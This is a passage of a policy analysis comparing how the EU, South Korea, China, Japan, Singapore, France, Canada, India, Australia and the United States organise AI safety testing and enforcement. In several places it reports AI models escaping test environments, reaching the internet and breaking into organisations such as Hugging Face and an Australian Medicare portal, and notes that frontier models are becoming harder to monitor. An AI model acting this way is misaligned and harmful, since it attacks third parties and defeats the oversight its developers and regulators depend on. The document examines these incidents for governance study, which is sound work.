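The law lets the office make up for this by using outsiders. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel to run an evaluation, keep a standing list of approved experts or hire testers through ordinary public procurement. In the summer it appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford whose subjects include model testing, as its lead scientific adviser. Most of the panel's members work in academia and serve for 24 months at a time, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. They can give good advice on an evaluation,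 but few will have the weeks needed to run one.

Specialist testing companies could do more of the practical work, but they may have trouble showing that they are independent. When the Commission judges whether experts are independent, it must consider any contract they have had with a developer in the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it counts against many of the people with the most experience, because developers are also the main customers for this kind of testing. Christoph already describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin.

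The objection about expertise is therefore strong in practice, but it is mostly an objection to the EU's budget, since nothing in the AI Act stops the Commission from hiring a hundred more scientists. Until it does, the office has too few people to make full use of the access it has a right to. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three civil society groups, including Pour Demain, described the result in an open letter in November. They wrote that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them.

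### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The office faced a serious case almost as soon as it could enforce the rules. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen did not name the developers to the news site that broke the story. In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had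 already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had found these insufficient.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

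On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In these two cases, the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers. It has not announced any tests of either company's models or any fines.

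Critics of compulsory testing can fairly call this slow. If the proceedings open in December, about five months will have passed since the incidents, which is a long time in frontier AI. Some supporters of the AI Act are impatient too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

But the Commission sent its first requests within weeks of gaining the power to make them, and the law did not require it to wait until December for the next step. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect, though none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

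Politics may slow enforcement as much as procedure does. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Most leading developers are American, so any large fine under the AI Act risks a trade dispute. An institute that only publishes test results is much less likely to cause one.

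The objection about scope is harder to answer. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers told Euronews that this puts them outside the law. Virkkunen disagrees. In October she said that the existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Bloomberg's sources made the narrower argument that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

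This argument seems plausible for a model already on sale, because its developer has a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks. It is weaker for a model that nobody outside the company can use. If the courts read the exemption broadly, a developer could keep its most capable model in-house for years, use it for its own research and never be subject to these duties. The AI Office would then have its strongest rights after release, whereas the UK institute has tested models before release because developers let it.

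The two cases also offer a little evidence on candour, the main argument for voluntary testing. If the report about the documents is right, both companies volunteered less than the regulator wanted. Developers may hold back from a body that can fine them, or companies may hold back from everyone after an embarrassing incident, in which case a tester needs the power to compel answers. The evidence fits both explanations equally well, and telling them apart would require knowing what the same companies told the British and American institutes about the same incidents.

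### South Korea separates the institute from the powers

The Korean institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory. It gained a legal basis later through the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 12 allows the science and ICT minister to run an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, studying evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with foreign bodies.

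The article gives the institute tasks but leaves powers over developers to the ministry. Under Article 32, companies whose systems used more than a set amount of computing in training must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and submit the results to the minister. The decree that implements the act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. These duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and could have serious, widespread effects on people's safety or rights. Few models are likely to meet all these conditions.

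If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send officials to investigate and order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won (around $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none are expected before late January 2027. A foreign company that wants to keep doing business in Korea may still obey to protect its reputation and its relations with the government.

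In theory, this arrangement could combine the advantages of both models. Developers could speak openly to scientists who cannot punish them, and the ministry could step in if a developer ignored a serious finding. But the institute works for the same minister who enforces the act, so a cautious lawyer would assume that anything it learns could reach the ministry's investigators, and might advise a company to treat the institute and the ministry as one. A firm rule on what the institute may pass on would help.

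The Korean institute therefore resembles its British counterpart more than it does the AI Office. The Korean statute makes it harder for a future government to drop the institute's work quietly, although it provides only that the minister "may" run such a body.

### China's association and its registration system

China has an association that deals with foreign institutes and a separate state system that checks AI services before launch.

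The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in Paris in February 2025, around the time of that year's AI summit, and presents itself as China's counterpart to the institutes abroad. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The association is closer to the state than the Chinese network that Araujo and colleagues left out of their 2024 survey, and it gives foreign scientists and officials a Chinese body to talk to.

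The association resembles an institute in its subject and diplomatic role, but it has no known mandate to test models for the state, and it cannot demand access to a model or stop a release. Chinese laboratories do the kind of research that institutes do. In 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

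Those powers belong to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register. The company does the assessment itself or hires someone else, then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there review the results and can try out the model before the central administration makes the final decision. A service that needs registration cannot lawfully launch without it. The Chinese rules therefore deal more completely with developers that refuse testing than the EU's AI Act does, because the Act lets a company release its model without the AI Office's approval.

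The tests cover quite different content from what an institute would choose. China's first detailed rules for the assessment, from February 2024, began their list of risks with threats to "core socialist values", a category that covers political content the government forbids. The other risks included discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. The rules required a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors had to sample at least 1,000 of the model's answers and find at least 90% of them acceptable. They also needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

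Such a test mainly measures what a model is willing to say, rather than what it can do. In principle, a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could pass the Chinese assessment if it gave acceptable answers. Registration is a licensing system that includes this test, and the test serves censorship at least as much as safety. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not their test results, so scientists elsewhere learn little from the tests.

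The Chinese measures have a gap similar to the European one, because they exempt companies and laboratories that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If a Chinese developer's model broke into another company's systems during an internal test, the registration rules would not apply, and the authorities would have to rely on China's general laws on hacking and cybersecurity.

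## Coordinating existing bodies and helping industry: Japan, Singapore, France, Canada, India and Australia

Most countries have no leading frontier developer to test or regulate. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but the strongest models available there come from abroad, as they do in Japan, Singapore, India and Australia. Unlike the British and American institutes, the institutes in these six countries mostly connect experts who already work in public bodies and universities, and help companies and ministries use AI safely.

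| Country | Start | Host | Legal form | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Joint body of 12 ministries and agencies | Not stated in its 2026 report |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, at a university | Existing centre with an added role | S$50 million for the centre, from 2022 |
| Canada | November 2024 | Industry department | Government programme with two research streams | C$50 million over five years |
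| France | January 2025 | Four existing bodies | No new legal entity | No single budget |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission | Hub with partner institutions | ₹204.6 million for the mission's safety work |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Industry department | Part of the department | A$29.9 million |

### Why a small hub might be enough

The case for these institutes starts with where most people are likely to be harmed. Suppose a city puts a child benefit chatbot on its website. It runs on an American model that has passed every test for dangerous knowledge, but someone has connected it to last year's rules, so it tells parents they have missed a deadline that is still a month away. A laboratory in London could not find this mistake by studying the model, because the error is in the documents. The people most likely to notice it work for the city or for the ministry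 that pays the benefit.

Governments also already employ many of the experts they need. France's national metrology laboratory, for example, has specialised in measuring AI systems for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems, according to LNE (2025). A new testing laboratory would have to compete for such people with industry and with the government's own agencies. A hub can leave these experts in their current jobs, identify what each of them knows, and prevent the health ministry and the police from writing separate guides to the same risk.

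Araujo and colleagues partly support this argument. They expected sector-specific agencies to deal better with AI's effects on their sectors, and they noted the criticism that new institutes might duplicate existing bodies. But they thought the risks from the most advanced models required a dedicated body, because those models change so quickly.

These governments also want people to use more AI. Japan's AI plan, published in English by the Cabinet Office of Japan (2026), presents AI as a possible remedy for population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. The remedy will not work if the public distrusts AI, so safety guidance becomes part of economic policy. An institute's safety work can conflict with the goal of adoption. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, noted that Singapore's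 centre had to balance safety against innovation and adoption. If ministers judge an institute by how many companies adopt AI, its staff have a reason to keep their guidance easy to follow.

A hub without its own testers also depends on what others find. Suppose a new model is very good at breaking into the control systems of power stations. The hub would learn this only if the developer or a foreign institute chose to share it. Its staff would struggle to judge whether the test was sound, and they would have few results of their own to offer in exchange. Developers also seem to care about the quality of an institute's work. Some told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it was first.

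Defenders of the hub can reply that a model's hacking ability is the same in every country, so another laboratory repeating the British tests would add little. A smaller country could learn more by testing what the others neglect, such as how a model behaves in the local language or in local hospitals.

This is a good reply as long as the foreign results keep coming. When British testers temporarily lost access to new models in September 2026, a hub that relied on their results would have lost its source too, and would have had no say in ending the dispute. The argument for a hub that only coordinates is therefore strong for everyday harms but much weaker for the most dangerous capabilities, where a late warning does the most harm. The natural compromise is a hub with enough testers to check other people's results, and Japan is moving towards one.

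### Japan builds a hub for twelve ministries

The Japanese institute has its secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. In a July 2026 presentation, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) also calls the IPA the Innovation Platform Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including those for defence, police and agriculture, along with five technical organisations, including the IPA and the research institute RIKEN. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and a committee under the institute's director oversees the projects. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo, so she also sees AI safety from the perspective of a user of AI.

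Most of the institute's products are for organisations that build or use AI systems. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists guides to evaluating AI systems, attacking them to find weaknesses, managing data quality and responding to incidents. In March 2026 the institute added a handbook for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer. The institute's definition of AI safety includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security, so a Japanese company worried about a biased recruitment tool can get help from it. The British government put bias outside its own institute's remit.

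A company that reads a guide still has to turn general advice into test questions, run them and interpret the answers, and many companies have nobody who can do this. In September 2025 the institute released a free evaluation tool with its own test data. The source code is open, so a hospital could add questions about medicines and a bank could add questions about loans. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. Separately, more than 30 organisations have joined working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and how to assess whether a system meets requirements.

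According to the status report, the institute is a "virtual organization" whose members work under different rules for handling information, and its many layers of governance make it hard to respond "flexibly and promptly". This is a serious weakness because new AI models can appear every few weeks. If a RIKEN researcher finds a way to make a popular model reveal private data, the institute may first have to work out which ministries may see the details and on whose computers.

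The institute is also small, with about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026. It estimated that the US centre had 60 and the UK institute 200. These comparisons are rough, since it also put the EU's AI Office at about 60, less than half the number a Commission official gave in July. The report attributes the institute's size to a shortage of AI specialists and to limits on civil servants' pay and conditions, which ministers could fix.

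In December 2025 the Japanese government proposed doubling the staff of its AI safety institute in a draft plan, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. In the draft, the government also offered subsidies to smaller companies that adopt AI and said it was "crucial to dispel the public's concerns". The cabinet approved the final plan on 23 December under Japan's AI Act, which had come fully into force that September. The act sets no penalties for developers, but the institute, which is older than the act, now plans to give technical support to government investigations under Article 16, including cases of deepfakes and copyright infringement.

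The most important change is that the institute now plans to build a system for independent evaluations and use it to study how people could abuse frontier models. In 2024 it expected to rely on tests done elsewhere. The reorganisation fits this plan. The March report described six teams, while the July presentation shows three, one of which is for evaluation and research. A cooperation agreement with Anthropic, in place since October 2025, also gives the institute a direct link to a frontier developer.

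Japan has therefore largely accepted the main objection to its original design, and while it is keeping the hub, it no longer assumes that the hub can do without testers. A staff of thirty, or even sixty, could not match the British programme, but it could repeat a few important foreign tests and check whether the results hold in Japanese. That would be enough to catch a gross error in a foreign report, and it would give the institute something to trade.

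### Singapore gives the job to a university centre

In May 2024, Singapore's government designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The centre studies "trust technologies", which make digital systems safer and protect people's data. According to the centre's *About Us* page, a grant of S$50 million (about US$37 million) that started in October 2022 funds its work. The grant covers all of the centre's research, so only part of it goes to AI safety.

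The institute is also shaped by its partner, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which helps pay for the university centre. IMDA is a statutory board (a government agency with its own legal identity) that promotes and regulates the telecoms and media industries. According to Singapore AISI, the institute develops policy, drives technical work and builds international partnerships. The centre contributes researchers, while IMDA can turn their ideas into policy and has daily contact with the companies concerned. IMDA (2026) contrasts this system with importing a governance model from the United States or Europe.

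The Centre for Future Generations found that using an existing centre did not slow Singapore's start, even though staff at such centres already have other work. Singapore had tested a frontier model for weaknesses by 2024. The Centre's brief suggests that an established body's experience and working procedures can make up for some lost flexibility. Singapore also had a second, more flexible body, the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up in 2023 to develop testing tools with industry.

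Much of Singapore's work deals with Asian languages and cultures. IMDA runs a regular red-teaming challenge in which people from several countries try to make models produce harmful answers. A model may refuse to repeat an ethnic stereotype in English but accept it in Tamil or Thai. The Japanese institute takes part, and in January 2026 it brought private security companies along. A laboratory in London or Washington would find this kind of testing hard to do well, which supports the argument for dividing up the work.

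On 18 May 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, announced a programme to accredit independent companies that test AI systems. The AI Verify Foundation calls it the first of its kind in Asia. Businesses that want their AI systems tested often cannot tell which testers are competent, and accreditation is meant to help them choose. It also lets the government increase the amount of testing without hiring all the testers itself. The programme's value will depend on its entry requirements, because weak testers will get an official endorsement if these are too easy, and a small country may have hardly any testers left if they are too strict.

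### France joins four bodies without creating a fifth

The French institute, INESIA, takes coordination furthest. The government inaugurated it on 31 January 2025 without giving it a legal identity. It consists of researchers and engineers from four bodies:

- ANSSI, the cyber agency
- Inria, the national institute for computer science research
- LNE, the metrology laboratory
- PEReN, a government unit of data specialists that helps regulators examine digital platforms

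The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers it together with the economy ministry's directorate for business.

INESIA was quick to set up because France did not need a new law, a recruitment campaign or a building, and the experts stayed in their existing teams. Inria and LNE had already been working on an AI evaluation centre in 2024, so part of the partnership was in place. However, an institute without legal identity cannot hire people or sign contracts, so one of its members has to do so instead. Each member also has its own priorities. If a large cyberattack hits French hospitals, ANSSI may well want its specialists back, even if INESIA has already planned work for them.

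Funding is just as dispersed. In September 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Inria runs it under France 2030, the government's investment plan. Inria is a member of INESIA and the programme covers the same subject, but it is Inria's own programme, so its budget does not show how much INESIA as a whole can spend.

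INESIA gave its first large public presentation of its work on 7 December 2026. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four subjects: cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive biological and chemical knowledge, and information manipulation. For the last, researchers measure how models respond to competing narratives in public debate. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN also published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity.

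These subjects are closer to the British institute's than to the Japanese one's. France uses a coordinator's structure for work that is largely about national security, so an institute's structure does not determine its subjects. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes a country far behind the United States and China in building models, and now trying to gain influence through its expertise in AI safety. This gives France a stronger motive than the others to test frontier models, because it cannot gain much influence that way by repeating other people's findings.

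For 2027, INESIA plans to develop "sovereign" skills in attacking models to find their weaknesses, which presumably means skills that France can use without foreign help. It also plans to follow the diagnosis of incidents and work more closely with other institutes. Its findings already support the enforcement of the EU's AI Act, so a French team with no powers of its own may discover a problem that the AI Office can order a developer to fix. The Japanese and Singaporean institutes do not have this advantage.

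On the same day in December, Inria, ANSSI, PEReN and the data protection regulator, CNIL, also released the first version of PANAME, a tool for ordinary users of AI. This free software library checks whether a model has retained personal data from its training. Lausson (2026) recalls in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that people could once get ChatGPT to reveal such data by making it repeat the word "poem". CNIL is not a member of INESIA, and LNE did not take part, so the French bodies can evidently form a different team for each problem. They could probably have done this without INESIA, which makes it hard to say how much the institute adds.

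### Canada and India pay others to do the research

Canada and India rely more on universities. The Canadian institute opened inside the federal industry department in November 2024. The Centre for Future Generations describes the institute's funding of C$50 million over five years as modest but stable. That is C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million, less than the US centre receives.

Canada divides its research into two streams. The National Research Council, a government organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses. CIFAR, a charity that has supported Canadian AI research for decades, funds projects that researchers propose.

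The difference matters most when time is short. If a minister needs to know within days whether a new model can forge convincing court evidence, the government can assign the question to its own scientists, but not reasonably to a professor with a two-year grant to study something else. However, the professor may notice a problem that no minister has asked about, and can publish embarrassing findings without a department's permission. Grants also reach people who would never become civil servants, which is useful in a country whose universities employ some of the world's best-known AI researchers.

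Having both streams is sensible in principle, but with so little money each has to be small. The directed stream could not pay for regular tests of frontier models. Canada's system looks better suited to producing new methods than to warning ministers.

India chose what it calls a hub-and-spoke design for its institute. A small central team sets priorities, and partners such as universities, research institutes and companies do most of the work. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute on 30 January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. Its projects have covered bias, privacy, deepfake detection and "machine unlearning", which means removing something a model learned in training.

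Unlike France's INESIA, whose four members are all public bodies contributing existing staff, the Indian hub can choose new partners for each round of projects and attract them with grants. That suits a very large country with many languages, where a team in Chennai may know far more than one in Delhi about how a model handles Tamil. But the hub relies on grants to keep its partners. When a grant ends, the team that built a deepfake detector may move on to other work and leave nobody to update it.

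There is little money for coordinating them. When the cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, it set aside about ₹104 billion (roughly $1.25 billion), mostly for computing power, start-ups and applications. The "safe and trusted AI" part, to which the institute belongs, received ₹204.6 million (around $2.5 million), or about 0.2% of the total.

The figure is consistent with what Araujo and colleagues observed in the Indian debate before the institute existed, when people acknowledged the need for safety but cared most about what AI could do for health, education and agriculture. India would be an obvious candidate for the innovation-focused second wave of institutes they had suggested, but its safety budget is so small that it is hard to tell whether India has a different idea of safety or gives it a low priority.

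India also remains outside the main international network of institutes, although it hosted a global AI summit in February 2026 at which the network met. The Japan AI Safety Institute's July list of the network's ten members includes the other five countries described here, but not India. Kenya is the only African member.

### Australia adds an office and proposes a regulator

Australia's institute is the newest of the six. The government announced it in November 2025, placed it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and gave it A$29.9 million, with a planned start in early 2026. Its job was to study new AI capabilities and share what it learned with ministers and existing regulators, who would go on applying their own laws. The hub argument clearly applies here, because the consumer regulator already knows about misleading products and the medicines regulator about medical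 devices, so the institute could add AI expertise without competing with them.

An incident soon cast doubt on that argument. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). The agent was a foreign developer's system, and better guidance for Australian users of AI would probably not have prevented the incident. A country without frontier developers can evidently be harmed by frontier models that none of its own organisations chose to use. The government ordered a review of its readiness for such risks, published as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

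On 15 July the government also created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. Its task is to coordinate other departments' work and to "design and legislate" a national AI standard, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. The standard is a set of legal requirements that will include copyright protection for Australian creators and rules on the energy and water that large data centres use. *Australia creates Office of AI under Prime Minister* (Mitchell, 2026) adds safety, security, productivity and effects on workers to the list of policy subjects.

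Australia therefore has two bodies that could each be described as a hub. The office works on policy and law from the centre of government, while the institute provides technical advice from the industry department. The office's official description includes plans to work closely with that department but does not mention the institute. This could work well if the office asks the institute for evidence before drafting a rule. But the office has the prime minister's attention and a much wider brief, so technical advice on frontier models could easily be overlooked amid debates about water and copyright.

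The larger change came on 10 November, when the government proposed an AI safety regulator. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* links the proposal to the Medicare incident. Frontier developers would have six obligations, including reporting incidents rapidly and having their models independently evaluated. The government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027 and has not set the penalties.

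Australia went from announcing a hub to proposing a regulator in less than a year. If Parliament agrees, someone will have to carry out or check those independent evaluations. The institute could do it, which would bring Australia closer to South Korea's division between institute and ministry, but A$29.9 million would not pay for regular testing of every frontier model for long. Private companies could also do it, though the government would then soon need a way to recognise good ones, as Singapore does.

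### One chatbot in Japan and Singapore

Suppose a Japanese ministry and a Singaporean ministry each want to test a child benefit chatbot before opening it to the public. Neither country's institute would normally do the testing, but each could make it easier.

The Japanese ministry could start with the institute's guides and free evaluation tool. Its staff would decide what matters most, such as correct deadlines, protection of personal data and equal treatment of foreign residents. They would add questions on these points to the tool's test data, run them and read the failures. A few colleagues would then spend a day trying to trick the chatbot, following the institute's red teaming guide. This would cost little, and the ministry could repeat it whenever the benefit rules changed.

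It could also go wrong without anyone noticing. The tool would reveal the mistaken deadline only if somebody had written a question about deadlines and knew the right answer. The people running the test might also have promised the minister an April launch. Japan has an interest in solving this problem. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports that the government planned to offer a generative AI platform to more than 100,000 officials from about May 2026. With that many users, ministries will have many systems to check and few specialists to do it.

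The Singaporean ministry could do much the same, since the AI Verify Foundation also offers free testing software. Or it could hire an outside company accredited by the new programme. The tester would have seen other chatbots fail and would know where to look for problems. It would also have less reason to care about the launch date, though it might still want the ministry to hire it again. Parents, journalists and members of parliament would have more reason to trust its report than one the ministry wrote about itself.

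The outside test would cost more and take time to arrange, and its results would go out of date. If the developer replaced the underlying model a month later, the Japanese ministry could rerun its questions the next morning. The Singaporean ministry would have to pay for another test, run one itself or rely on a report about the old version.

A sensible ministry would want both an independent test before launch and its own weekly checks afterward. The two systems seem to be becoming more alike, as Japan plans third-party evaluation and Singapore offers free software. Neither kind of test would reveal much about a hidden weakness in the underlying model, such as a phrase that makes it ignore its instructions. For that, the ministry would still depend on the developer or on an institute that had tested the model itself.

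## Testing led by security agencies

Security agencies have secret knowledge of who attacks computer networks and how, which civilian testers mostly lack. This is a reason to let these agencies lead the testing if cyberattacks are the most urgent danger from frontier models. The United States moved furthest in this direction in June 2026. President Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, the job of deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need special treatment.

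### The case for the security agencies

If the NSA discovered that foreign hackers had broken into several water companies through a particular industrial controller, it would make sense to test whether a new AI model could break into the same controller. A civilian tester wouldn't know to try this, and the NSA couldn't publish the test because the hackers would learn that someone had noticed them.

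Secret tests also make it harder for developers to prepare a model for the questions, whether deliberately or by accident. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which often includes published test questions, so a high score on a published test may only show that the model was trained on the answers.

Security agencies also have the buildings, networks and vetted staff to protect an unreleased model from theft by foreign spies. They already work with the companies that run power grids, water supplies and banks, so they can warn those companies before the model is released. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) similarly says that the government can help companies decide which software flaws to fix first, because it knows what foreign states want to sabotage and which industries criminals are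 targeting.

These are good reasons to involve the agencies, but not all of them justify putting the agencies in charge. The UK institute consults the NCSC when it builds cyber ranges but runs the tests itself. Other bodies also have secure buildings. The agencies' knowledge of attackers is the hardest advantage for a civilian body to copy, and it matters much more for hacking than for most other risks.

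### Mythos changes the politics

Until 2026 the US centre did most of the American government's known testing of frontier models. Then, in April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had a version for security work called GPT-5.5-Cyber, had matched Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Chinese developers were also trying to catch up, so persuading one American company to hold back one model would not have helped for long.

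The new models also left defenders with less time. Attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into an attack within minutes, and the security company Mandiant found in March that attacks came an average of seven days before patches. This made a few weeks' warning before a model's release much more valuable, especially to the agencies that defend networks. Only two months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use the company's new models anyway.

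Early access could have gone to the US centre instead of the security agencies. In May the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, pointed out that the centre already had agreements with developers to test models before release, and that many other leading developers had just joined Anthropic and OpenAI in taking part. The think tank endorsed a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier for developers to give the centre access to models with significant new abilities a few weeks before release. The proposal would need no new law. The White House adopted a similar timetable but gave the leading role to other agencies.

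Trump was due to sign the executive order on voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews, but the order he signed on 2 June did not include them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

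### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* put three departments in charge of its section on frontier models: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through CISA. They had 60 days to create a test and a framework for using it.

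The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The departments also use it to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other War Department officials as appropriate.

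The order gives no public definition of a covered model, so an American developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The first part of the voluntary framework lets it ask while the model is still in development. In contrast, developers can check for themselves whether a model passes the EU's computing threshold.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model before the public does, although many summaries describe the period as 30 days before public release. For example, if a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 1 September, and the public might not get the model until November. The order does not set a minimum gap between the partners' access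 and the public's.

The developer and the government choose the partners together. The aim is to give defenders, particularly those who run critical infrastructure, time to find weaknesses in their own systems with the model. The order does not set a pass mark or specify what should happen if the model proves very dangerous.

NIST, the US centre's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The three departments must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the test and the framework. But the NSA director does not have to consult NIST before designating a model. The order does not mention the US centre, which can still test models under its own agreements.

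The order's section on frontier models ends with a rule that it may not be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An article in Just Security, a website on law and national security, argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. However, the rule covers only that section, and the government has other powers.

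### How voluntary the framework is

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to take them offline. The administration relaxed the restrictions within weeks. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. OpenAI launched the model more widely after the administration reportedly gave its approval in July.

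*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Democratic-leaning think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but says that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic. The choice of partners may also have become less voluntary. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of organisations that could use their most advanced cyber models. The White House told CNBC that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

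The evidence of pressure is strong, since OpenAI itself gave it as the reason for its limited launch. The evidence of a licensing system is weaker, because a licence normally has published conditions and a company can challenge a refusal in court. Pressure without these protections could be worse for a developer than licensing. Even a company that faces no direct threat may lose out by not taking part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that it may find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner.

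The administration finished the framework in early August and briefed a small group of technology companies on it, but decided not to publish it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as a test of hacking abilities, completed weeks after rogue AI agents broke into several companies. The administration was also considering extending it to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Extending it would be awkward because nobody can limit access to trusted partners once a developer has published a model's weights.

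In September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By mid-October the text was still secret. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. Without the text or any results, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA's tests have led a developer to change a model.

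In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to go further and require federal safety standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The order also directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI models were finding software flaws faster than people could check and fix them, and several organisations might unknowingly be scanning the same software. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to patch first. AI developers and infrastructure companies take part voluntarily.

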